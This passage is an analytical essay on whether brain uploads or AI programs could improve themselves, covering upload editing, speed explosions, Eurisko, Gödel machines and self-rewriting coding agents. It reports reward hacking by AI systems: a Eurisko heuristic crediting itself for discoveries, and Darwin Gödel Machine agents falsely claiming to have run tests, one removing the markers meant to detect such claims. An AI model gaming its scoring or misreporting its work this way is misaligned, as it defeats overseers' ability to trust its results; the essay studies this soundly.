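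The worm shows that researchers can map a nervous system without being able to explain it, but it is weaker evidence about uploads because worm researchers don't yet have a complete working model. The makers of an upload would have one by definition, so they would already have found the missing signal strengths. Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, since engineers know every weight and still can't explain most of what the network does. An upload would also be far easier to study than a living animal, because its operators could record every simulated neuron at every instant, switch off any of them, rewind and try again. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. An upload would probably be hard to understand at first and gradually become easier.

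### Brown and Yudkowsky in 1999

By March 1999, people were already arguing over whether an upload could use its write access. That month, Billy Brown asked on a mailing list why anyone was so worried about a human upload. *Upgrading* (Yudkowsky, 1999) is a reply that quotes his message. Brown thought a lone upload was unlikely to make vast improvements to its brain, because the best theory was that the brain is a huge mass of interconnected neural nets, possibly with some more orderly software running on top. He added that by the time the upload had finished "his first primitive neurohack", plenty of other people would have uploaded themselves too.

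Brown thought that a seed AI closely modelled on the human brain would have similar problems. The designs he considered promising had a built-in faculty for writing code and an architecture that someone could understand with a reasonable amount of thought. He thought a system without that simplicity would have "a much flatter enhancement curve (albeit still exponential)". So he expected a brain-like mind to improve itself slowly, but he never argued that it couldn't do so at all.

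Yudkowsky agreed, and thought the upload's position was even worse than Brown had described. He expected the brain's low-level algorithms to be impossible to understand without a specialized mental faculty for them, and compared the task to searching for the "spirit" of a work of art pixel by pixel. He added documentation to Brown's list of what a self-improver needs. If the connections between parts are well documented, a designer can add new parts that work with the old ones, even if nobody understands the old ones.

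He still thought an upload would eventually be able to rewrite its own mind, and he described how he would do it. He would leave the brain's modules alone at first and decode the signals that pass between them, which would presumably have a simpler format. He could then process a module's output before the next one received it, attach a new module, or replace an old one. He would also try to reprogram his visual cortex to model neurons instead of light, so he could perceive neural circuits as people perceive objects. With that ability, he would look for modules that work by searching through possibilities and give them more computing power. Throughout, he would keep backups and operate on a duplicate.

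Working on a duplicate is the soundest part of this plan, because it makes mistakes reversible and requires no discoveries about the brain. The other steps depend on facts that nobody has established. Two regions of a person's brain develop together, so the signals between them may be as hard to read as the regions themselves. A chess program has a line of code that sets how many moves ahead it looks, but it is unclear whether any part of the brain has a comparable setting. The plan for the visual cortex is also somewhat circular, because it requires rebuilding one region to learn how to rebuild regions. Yudkowsky chose the visual cortex because scientists already understood it relatively well, which reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it.

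Yudkowsky disagreed with Brown about whether the first upload would have company. Brains use much more memory relative to processing power than computers do, so he reasoned that a machine with enough memory to hold an upload would have processing power to spare. He expected the first upload to run at "days per second, or even years per second". At one day per second, ten years of study would take about an hour, and nobody else would have time to catch up. Zanichelli and colleagues partly support the premise, since they find that memory limits mammal-sized simulations more than raw processing power does. But they name the speed of communication between processors as the other limit, and that could slow an upload however fast each processor was.

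Yudkowsky wasn't worried about uploads, mainly because he thought uploading would require such advanced technology that anyone who could do it could easily write a seed AI instead. If so, an upload would never be the first mind able to improve itself, even if it could modify its own neurons.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers generalizes Brown's worry by contrasting brain emulation with extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people who have trained one AI can usually find a better learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make our babies geniuses.

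Emulation resembles reproduction in this respect. If a rough scan of Einstein produces a slightly confused Einstein, a better scan produces a less confused one. A perfect scan produces an Einstein exactly as intelligent as the original, and the copying can't be improved any further.

The term applies to methods, though, and the product of a non-extendible method might still be improved in some other way. Chalmers suggests that people might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from the simulations to build a better mind on different principles. He adds that emulations on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might reach greater-than-human AI sooner than we could. He concludes that emulation would need to be supplemented by another method, but would probably help researchers find one soon. His distinction therefore implies that the ability to make uploads would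 not by itself bring the ability to improve them, but it doesn't rule out an upload being a seed AI.

Chalmers also considers the possibility that human intelligence is at a local maximum, which would be more serious for uploads. Every small change to a brain at a local maximum makes it worse, even if some very different design would be much better. He doesn't find this very plausible for intelligent systems in general. It is more plausible for small edits to a human brain, because small changes to brains have arisen over a very long period of evolution, and natural selection has presumably kept many of those that helped.

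### Selection among edited copies

Brown's argument assumes that whoever edits a brain model must understand it. But people bred faster horses for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applies much the same method to uploads. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Make many copies of one upload, which serves as the template.
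2. Alter the software of each copy in a different way, for example to mimic the effect of a drug, an operation or a genetic change.
3. Run the copies and test how well they work.
4. Delete the ones that did badly, make the best one the new template, and start again.

Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. The process could continue despite the failures as long as the operators could delete them and reuse the computing power. This is why he is interested in what he calls superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. He also notes that some alterations might work only in the mind where they were first found. That would favor large families of copies, since every member could use what the others discovered.

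This is the best answer to Brown, because it needs only write access and a test. Its weakness is that the human brain may already be at a local maximum. If evolution has already found most of the small changes that help, a search through small changes will find little. But evolution worked under restrictions that don't apply to software. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the food its owner can find, whereas an upload's brain could be twice as large and use ten times the energy if somebody paid for the hardware. Changes that would have made our ancestors' brains too large or too energy-hungry might therefore help an upload. Nobody knows how many such changes there are, or how many of them an editor could reach one step at a time.

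### A year of trials

Some arithmetic shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that an operator runs 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed, and tests each edit for 10 days as the copy experiences them. Each trial then takes a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours, and the number of trials in a year is:

1,000 × 100 × 365 ÷ 10 = 3,650,000

This would take 100,000 times the computing power of a single upload running at human speed. The operator's gain depends on the share of edits that help. Suppose also that each helpful edit raises a copy's performance by 1 per cent, that these gains compound, and that the test always identifies the helpful edits correctly. Seventy such edits would double the copy's performance.

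| Share of edits that help | Helpful edits found | Time to find 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 365 a year | About 10 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 or 4 a year | About 19 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 every 27 years | About 1,900 years |

The outcomes range from a takeoff in the first row to no useful improvement in the last. Nobody has the evidence to tell which would happen, because nobody has tried this kind of edit on a human mind.

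The share would depend heavily on the type of edit. An operator who adjusted a hundred trillion synapses one at a time would need about 27 million years to try each once, and would probably see no effect from any of them. Shulman has much coarser alterations in mind. Caffeine, for example, blocks one type of receptor wherever it occurs in the brain, and in an upload a single change to the rule for that receptor might do the same. There are far fewer such edits to try, and pharmacology already offers some clues about which are worth trying. Even a partial understanding of the brain could therefore move an operator from a lower row of the table to a higher one. Brown was right that understanding is important, but an upload might need much less than a full explanation of its own mind.

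The assumption that the test is always right is also generous. Suppose a copy's daily score varies by about 10 per cent from day to day. An average over ten days would still vary by about 3 per cent, too much to reliably detect a gain of 1 per cent. To catch four out of five such gains while wrongly accepting only one useless edit in forty, the operator would have to repeat each edit in about 80 trials. The number of edits tested in a year would fall from 3.65 million to about 46,000, though the operator could recover some of that loss by dropping obvious failures early.

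Repeating a trial can't reveal harm that the test doesn't measure. An edit might make a copy quicker at puzzles but slowly damage its ability to form new memories, or cause an illness that takes a year to appear, and all 80 trials would end too soon to show it. If each trial lasted a subjective year, the same computers could complete only 100,000 a year. Some edits would also change what the copy cares about, which is another reason for an upload to be wary of them. But the operator could have an unedited copy of the same mind examine the edited one, a safeguard that a person taking an experimental drug lacks.

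Even if the search succeeds in producing a better upload, it need not involve recursive self-improvement. If a simple program proposes edits at random, a more intelligent copy doesn't improve the next batch of edits. The gains would compound only if the improved uploads took over choosing edits and designing tests. Until then, a human technician could run the whole procedure, and could run it just as well on an emulated mouse, because it depends on how easily the mind can be copied and altered, not on how intelligent it is.

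## Could uploads cause a takeoff without rewriting their minds?

If the search for useful edits failed, every upload would stay exactly as intelligent as the person whose brain it copies. But because it would still be software, its owner could run it on a faster computer, save it, and copy it as many times as the hardware allowed. Some writers think this would be enough to cause a takeoff.

### What an upload gains from being software

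Copying is probably the most important of these advantages. A human takes nine months to gestate and another two or three decades to become a productive worker. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, puts the average cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. The owner of a trained upload could copy it very quickly and would pay only for the hardware to run it.

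The number of copies depends on how much computing power each one needs. Sotala reports Sandberg and Bostrom's most likely range for running an upload in real time as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. A computer that could run one upload at the upper figure could run ten million at the lower one. Sotala also calculates that a digital mind could hack into enough personal computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, assuming computers 100 times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needs only 10¹³ operations per second. If an upload needed 10¹⁸, the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, the same computers could run only one, at about an eighth of human speed.

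Uploads need not retire or die of old age, so their skills could keep growing. But nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane for 300 years, and Yudkowsky warns in Hanson and Yudkowsky that uploads might all slowly go insane in the same way. An owner can get around an upload's ordinary tiredness by saving it when it is rested and keen to work, running it until it tires, then deleting the tired version and restarting the saved one. The restored upload remembers nothing of the last shift, so this suits answering letters better than a long research project, unless the upload leaves itself good notes.

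Copies of one person might also work together unusually well, like the superorganisms that Shulman describes. Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that a person whose salary rises a hundredfold can't buy a hundred times as many working hours in the day, but a group of copies can, as long as the work divides into parts. But Sotala thinks uploads might cooperate no better than people do now.

### One fast mind or a thousand slow ones

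Someone with 1,000 times the computing power needed to run one upload might run one mind at 1,000 times human speed, or 1,000 minds at normal speed. Either way, they would get 1,000 years of thinking per calendar year. The fast mind could finish a four-year doctoral thesis in 35 hours, while the 1,000 slower minds could finish 1,000 theses but would need four years to do it.

The fast mind is better for work in which each step depends on the last, such as a long proof, while the group is better for work that divides easily, such as reading a thousand medical records. The group also wastes less time waiting for the outside world. A week-long laboratory experiment would feel like 19 years to the fast mind.

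Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to describe how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster a group of uploads could work. If 95 per cent of a project divides perfectly among 1,000 uploads, they finish it about 20 times as fast as one upload would, because a single upload still has to do the other 5 per cent. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would finish the whole project 1,000 times as fast.

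Owners may not be free to choose between running an upload faster and running more copies. Sotala notes that recent gains in computing power have come increasingly from more processors rather than faster ones. That makes it easier to run more copies. But brains do a great deal in parallel, so an owner could also speed up one upload by spreading it over many processors, until communication between them limited its speed. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power could also give a mind something like a larger working memory. An unedited upload wouldn't gain this benefit, since its working memory would stay the size of the original person's.

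### Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times

If uploads help design faster computers, they can speed up their own thinking without changing their brain models. Sotala traces this idea, known as the speed explosion, to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff.

Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and uploads running at human speed take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The uploads then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and so on:

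2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On paper, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Solomonoff's population argument relies on more researchers rather than faster ones. If the price of computing halves, a fixed budget pays for twice as many machine researchers. If twice as many researchers halve the time to the next price halving, the doubling times shrink as they do in the speed argument. This version also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, which Amdahl's law gives some reason to doubt. *Digital Minds* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's 2022 prediction that even if people could afford only a few digital minds at first, their number could soon grow exponentially or faster, until something else limited it.

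Neither series holds when some part of the cycle doesn't speed up. Sotala's example is the time needed to build the new computers. The table adds a fixed building time to each doubling of speed.

| Building time per doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | No limit |
| 3 months | 6½ years | 3 months |
| 1 year | 14 years | 1 year |

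Without faster uploads, ten doublings would take 20 years even if building took no time. So a slow factory prevents the speed from becoming infinite but may still allow very fast growth.

The series also assumes that every doubling needs the same two years of thought. If each one needs twice as much thought as the last, the uploads' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling still takes two years. Eventually the designers would also reach the physical limits of computing.

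### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson set out his own forecast in November 2008, in a chapter of the debate called *Emulations Go Foom*. He expects dozens of groups to attempt an upload once investors can fund a project with a 1 per cent chance of success for less than a billion dollars, and he expects most of them to fail within a decade. When one succeeds, its nearest rivals are probably no more than about a year behind.

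The first upload may cost too much to be worth hiring, so the project tries many ways of simplifying the simulation, checking each time that the upload stays sane. Hanson expects these shortcuts to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further savings become hard to find. Some project, perhaps not the first, starts selling uploads once they are much cheaper than human professionals. Regulators take months or years to approve them, and businesses need time to reorganize around them.

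Owners then assign fast uploads to work such as improving emulation software and chips, and the whole economy speeds up. Hanson expects growth to settle at a new, faster rate, as he thinks it did after humans, farming and industry arrived. On his account, an upload can contribute without being an AI researcher, because cheap labour of any kind helps the economy grow and pay for more hardware.

The historical comparison is the weakest part of the forecast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later essay in which Hanson uses past trends to predict that the next transition will last roughly a decade, and objects that he gives no good reason to expect the trend to continue. Three earlier transitions give him very little to extrapolate from, and employers could not copy trained workers in any of them.

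### Shulman's case for a hard takeoff

Shulman replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, which considers what happens once an uploaded engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. A few thousand people have brought the project to that point, so research must still be productive at that scale. The project can then add researchers by adding hardware. With government backing, it could get a large share of the country's server farms and run millions of uploads at once.

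He describes the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and uploads have spent on improving emulation. The hardware available is *h*, and the efficiency, *e*, is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research makes the software more efficient, so *e* depends on *s*, and the stock of knowledge grows at the rate:

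d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

For example, suppose the stock starts at 10,000 researcher-years, and efficiency doubles whenever the stock doubles. Each doubling takes about seven years if the project starts with enough hardware for 1,000 uploaded researchers, and about two and a half days if it starts with enough for a million.

In this example, ten times as much hardware only divides every doubling time by ten, although Shulman writes that it would turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion. Later growth depends on how efficiency responds to research. If efficiency doubled only when the stock of research quadrupled, a million uploads would achieve the first doubling in about a week, but each later doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the tenth would take about ten years.

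The shortest of these times shouldn't be taken literally, because they assume that a million researchers are a thousand times as productive as a thousand, and they leave no time to check that each new version of an upload stays sane. Even so, Shulman's argument avoids the factory problem in Solomonoff's series, because he holds the hardware fixed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* calls this kind of process a "software" explosion. It distinguishes this from an "AI-technology" explosion, which also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion, which needs better chip production as well.

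### Would one project keep the gains?

Hanson objected that making uploads cheaply doesn't necessarily give a firm an advantage in improving them, because using its own uploads has an opportunity cost, the income the firm could have earned by renting them out. Suppose an upload costs $10 an hour to run, and customers would pay $100 an hour for its work. A firm that uses the upload for its own research pays the $10 and gives up $90 in profit, so the research costs it $100 an hour, the same as a rival who rents the upload. Yudkowsky replied that the leading firm gets its uploads "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds.

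Hanson's objection is a good one if the leader rents out its uploads. If it keeps them secret, its rivals can't rent them and must hire people. Shulman thought a private project could keep its uploads secret while selling the music, books and games they made. The economist James Miller pointed out that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it wanted. That would pay for more hardware and human staff, but the rival would still need time to build an upload.

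Hanson also doubted that a single group could get far ahead by improving its own tools. His example was Doug Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and an early hypertext system, partly to make itself better at developing tools. The team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. This is weaker evidence against Shulman's project, because a million uploaded engineers would be a large community, though copies of a few people might all miss the same insights.

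They also disagreed about loyalty. Shulman expected a project to choose people with shared aims, test their copies thoroughly, and regularly restore them from saved states. Hanson doubted that early copies would stay united, since even twins fight. Shulman also thought that a major government would seize any private project once it understood what uploads could do. Hanson accused him of assuming that everyone would behave as if they were at war, and saw uploads as another technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs.

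Much of this disagreement depends on how the leader's head start compares with the speed of improvement. Hanson's estimate of a one-year head start may well be right. In the example above, 1,000 uploads would raise efficiency by only about 10 per cent in that year, and rivals could catch up. If there were a million uploads, the leader would reach some physical limit long before the year ended.

The size of the first workforce depends on which technology arrives last. If it is computing power, the first upload will be slow and expensive. Miller imagines a group that spends $300 million to rent roughly $3 billion of hardware for 1,000 hours, and runs an upload at a tenth of human speed. That upload would experience about 100 hours, which is hardly enough to take over the world. If scanning or modelling arrives last, plenty of cheap hardware will already exist, and the first success could quickly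 lead to millions of copies. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that emulation is unusually likely to bring an abrupt jump, because researchers would be copying the brain's technology rather than designing it from scratch.

### More of the same, but faster

Yudkowsky agreed with much of what Shulman said about competition, but he didn't think Hanson's scenario was an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He saw uploads as "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and thought an economy full of them would be the same kind of economy running faster.

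In another chapter, *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky explains why he expects more from a change in the mind itself. He imagines two observers arguing about the first humans, after watching natural selection take hundreds of thousands of years to produce each complex adaptation. The sceptic supposes brains might be 50 per cent faster than evolution. The believer predicts that groups of brains will design whole machines within centuries, because abstract thought lets them skip designs they have never tried. More animals would have given evolution more mutations to test, but evolution would still have had to test them. Yudkowsky expects a similar difference between adding more human thinkers and changing how the thinking works.

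The comparison shows that a new kind of mind has made an enormous difference once, but it doesn't show that a second improvement of that size is possible, or that enough ordinary human thought couldn't find it.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether uploads in Hanson's scenario would stay unedited. He argued that anyone able to make uploads a thousand times more efficient, without driving them insane, could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the early efficiency gains would come from removing detail that the first emulation never needed. Engineers could, for example, replace a detailed model of a synapse's chemistry with a simple equation, as long as the upload behaved the same. Hanson seems right about those early gains, but further ones might mean replacing whole circuits with simpler modules, and the knowledge needed for that would also help with upgrades.

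Whether the result counts as a takeoff depends partly on whether the ability of a group counts. A million copies of a good engineer, each running at 1,000 times human speed, could do far more than any human organization, though no single copy would be cleverer than the engineer. Hanson was willing to call this "foom". In his later book, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he rejects a narrower idea, a "local" explosion in which one AI system and a small team begin with tiny resources, make a big innovation in the system's architecture, and rapidly pull ahead.

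The uploads could also produce a takeoff in the stricter sense by building something more intelligent than themselves. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a human. He asked whether the copies couldn't write a superhuman AI within a month. They would do about 83 million years of research in that time. Hanson expected the remaining problems to be very hard, but he conceded that such a wealthy society might well solve them.

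Uploads that caused a takeoff without rewriting their minds would be seed AIs in the broad sense but not the narrow one. Whether they could cause one would depend as much on their circumstances as on their intelligence. An uploaded researcher running at a tenth of human speed on a rented supercomputer would not start a takeoff. Any human-equivalent AI that runs as software could have the same advantages of speed and copying as uploads, even if it understood its own workings no better than we understand ours.

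## Which kinds of AI can modify themselves?

Any AI that runs as software could be run faster and copied, but whether it can usefully change itself depends on its design. The ability to rewrite its own code achieves little by itself. Yampolskiy notes that some computer viruses rewrite their code to evade detection software, without changing what the code does. To improve itself, a program also needs parts it can change with some idea of the result. An upload could edit its brain model but would not understand it. Designers of self-improving programs have tried to avoid that problem from the start.

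### AM and Eurisko

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built AM in the 1970s to discover mathematics. It began with concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding something interesting. Each concept included a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. AM made new concepts by altering these programs. Its test for a "set of sets", for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. By changing "set" to "list", AM got a test for a list of lists and could then explore that concept.

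This worked surprisingly well for a while. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM found that some factorizations are pairs and defined the numbers that have such factorizations, which gave it the primes. It then restricted addition to primes, examined the results, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers as sums of primes.

Then AM stopped finding much. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM's early success had been partly a fluke. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short piece of Lisp often produced a meaningful mathematical idea. As AM built on its discoveries, the tests grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to them rarely produced anything useful. AM also couldn't invent new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat and Brown considered this its ultimate limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

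Haase found another cause in AM's step from lists to numbers. One heuristic replaced every item in a list with the same token, so that all lists of five items became identical. Lenat named the resulting concept "Numbers". But the heuristic could recognize only a few patterns in the structure of lists, and its output no longer had that structure, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its discoveries as material for further ones.

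Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980) gives the example of a rule that destroys any unit that requires too many statistics, and that might eventually apply to itself. At first, each heuristic consisted of two blocks of Lisp, an "if" and a "then", some more than a page long, and altering a block almost always made it useless.

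Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of small labelled slots, which made the program more legible to itself. One slot might hold only the code that defined new concepts, which gave Eurisko information about that code's expected format, purpose and approximate running time. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same simple alterations began to produce good heuristics again.

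Eurisko could also learn from a bad edit. In one case it tried to make a successful heuristic more general by changing an "and" to an "or" in the test for when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed this test far more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried each some of the time, and eventually kept two.

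Eurisko had less success modifying its basic machinery. It could edit nearly all of its code, which was partly legible to it, but it had very little design skill. Lenat let it edit the main control loop, but every attempt caused bugs. He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Eurisko occasionally improved other parts of its code, for example by substituting a faster test of equality, though most such substitutions also caused bugs.

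Testing was also a problem. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, Lenat finally made a small part of the program that they couldn't modify, so that Eurisko's measure of success would remain meaningful.

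Eurisko's best-known success was in a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting loopholes in a long rulebook. The work took 1,300 hours of computing time. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. In elementary mathematics, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to the field. Lenat thought that such programs did best in fields that people had barely explored and that a computer could simulate.

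LessWrong calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. That is fair in the limited sense that Eurisko improved some of its rules for finding rules. But Lenat did so much of the selection that it is hard to tell how much each improvement helped Eurisko find the next.

### The Gödel machine

Eurisko made a change and then waited to see whether it helped. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel, would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its own code, its hardware, what it knows about its environment, and its utility, the measure of success it is trying to increase. One part of the program does ordinary work while another part searches for proofs. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Gödel Machines*, allows a rewrite only when the program has proved roughly this:

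expected utility of making the change now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side accounts for any better change the program might find later. The machine therefore won't take a small gain if the expected gain from waiting is larger. It can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The LessWrong entry that Trenor created describes the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification for a seed AI.

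The proofs are hard to find. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and a useful proof about a large program would be far longer. A search that followed the rules of logic would skip most of the meaningless strings, but the number of possibilities would still grow exponentially with the length of the proof.

A bigger difficulty is that many good changes can't be proved to be good. The machine might well prove that a faster way to sort a list is an improvement, because its axioms define sorting and specify the time each step takes. But the value of a new way of forming concepts depends on which problems the machine will meet, and the axioms may not settle that. Gödel also showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine would have to ignore any improvement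 whose value it couldn't prove.

The machine would also have to trust its successor. If the rewritten program will act on whatever it proves, the original needs some reason to think those proofs lead to true conclusions. But a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the original can't simply prove that a successor using the same axioms is reliable.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that substantially improves itself. Yampolskiy reports that the AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson think self-programming has to proceed by experiment, because proofs of correctness are intractable. That seems right for anything as complicated as a mind, though proofs could still be useful for small parts with exact specifications.

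### A mind that knows what its parts are for

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to choose changes to itself based on an understanding of what its parts do. He illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Aisa. At first Aisa only notices when it uses a particular heuristic. It then learns when it tends to use the heuristic and what usually follows, so it can predict its own behaviour. Finally, it might notice that giving a certain process more computing power produces thoughts that help with a certain kind of problem, and start allocating the extra power deliberately. Aisa can make this change without reading any code, because it knows what the process contributes.

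Yudkowsky thought a designed mind would be much easier to revise than an evolved one, because evolution can't make coordinated changes. His example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution can't easily reassign a spare word to a new amino acid, because almost every gene that used that word would then produce a faulty protein. A programmer who changes a data format can simultaneously update everything that reads it.

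He also expected an AI to have advantages as a programmer. Its designers might give it a built-in sense for code, it wouldn't get bored, and it could spend far more effort on small details than a person would.

This leads to his most direct argument that a human-equivalent AI could become a seed AI. If humans can improve an AI until it matches them, he thinks it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to say the AI could never learn to improve its own source code. Humans would already have solved that programming problem, and the AI would be their equal.

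The argument is good if people reach human-level AI by designing its parts. They would then understand those parts well enough to improve them, and could teach the AI what they knew. But the argument assumes that the intelligence is in the source code. If engineers reach human level by training a neural network, they will have learned how to train one but not how to revise the trained network.

Yudkowsky's design remains a proposal. In 2002 he complained that AI projects since Eurisko, the design's nearest ancestor, had made almost no use of its ideas. He guessed that this was because Eurisko's code was unavailable and the program was too complicated to rebuild quickly. According to LessWrong, the code did not become public until Lenat's death in 2023. By then most of the field was working on neural networks.

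### Why neural networks are harder to read

A neural network's code can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a language model like OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 600 lines. The largest version of GPT-2 has around 1.5 billion weights, and nobody wrote any of them. Training sets them by repeating a simple step. The program shows the network some text, measures the error in its predictions, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight:

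new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate is a small number that controls the size of each training step. After enough steps the network can write an essay, but no part of the code describes how to write one. A language model could explain all 600 lines perfectly and still know little about how it writes an essay, just as a person who has read about how neurons learn knows little about how their own brain does it.

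Reading the weights isn't a practical alternative. A model that could take in a million numbers at a time would need 100,000 passes to read 100 billion weights once, and the individual numbers would mean almost nothing to it. Researchers instead look for larger patterns in a network's activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

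So the model could add without knowing how it did so, much as people can recognize a face without knowing how. It had presumably learned to explain addition from textbooks and to do it through training. The researchers understood the process better by studying the model from outside, but they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

People can sometimes edit a network without understanding it well. Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) changed a small set of weights so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) found that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where best to edit it. Changing one fact is much easier than making a model better at reasoning, because the editor knows exactly what the new output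 should be.

Neural networks have one advantage over Eurisko's Lisp. Lenat compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable balance, where almost any random change causes an error. A network usually tolerates tiny changes to its weights, and training can calculate which ones will help, so a network can improve without anybody understanding it, given suitable data and a way to score the results. This makes legibility less important than Yudkowsky expected and testing more important.

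Today's systems also have parts that are easier to read than the weights. The scaffold, an ordinary program that gives a language model its instructions, tools and memory, is usually readable code, and so is the program that trains the model. Most recent experiments in self-modification have changed one of these two programs.

### Rewriting the scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that can rewrite itself, but replaces his proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The procedure repeats these steps:

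1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Show a language model the records of some of its failures, and ask for an improvement to the scaffold.
3. Have the agent make that change to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and in a separate run from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Among other things, the agents learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, edit more precisely, and produce several solutions and choose between them.

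The model's weights stayed the same throughout, as did the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmarks, which people had supplied. The researchers also tried a version in which the original agent made every change, so the editor never improved. This version did worse than the full system, which suggests that some of the gains helped to produce later ones, a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

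It's less clear how far the process could go. The starting scaffold was deliberately basic, and the best result was about level with the best human-designed open-source agents. A better scaffold helps a model use the ability it has, but probably can't make up for everything the model doesn't know. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) provides some evidence of this. The agent rewrote its own scaffold and went from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench problems, but gained little on reasoning tests where the underlying model already did well without help.

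The Darwin Gödel Machine also repeated one of Eurisko's mistakes. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, so the researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. Lenat had found 40 years earlier that a program able to edit its own scoring may raise its score without getting better.

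Two successors changed different parts of the procedure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system chooses each agent by its descendants' success. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the system improved from 40 to almost 57 per cent, slightly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same comparison, and used less than half the processor time. But people, not the agents, found this better selection rule.

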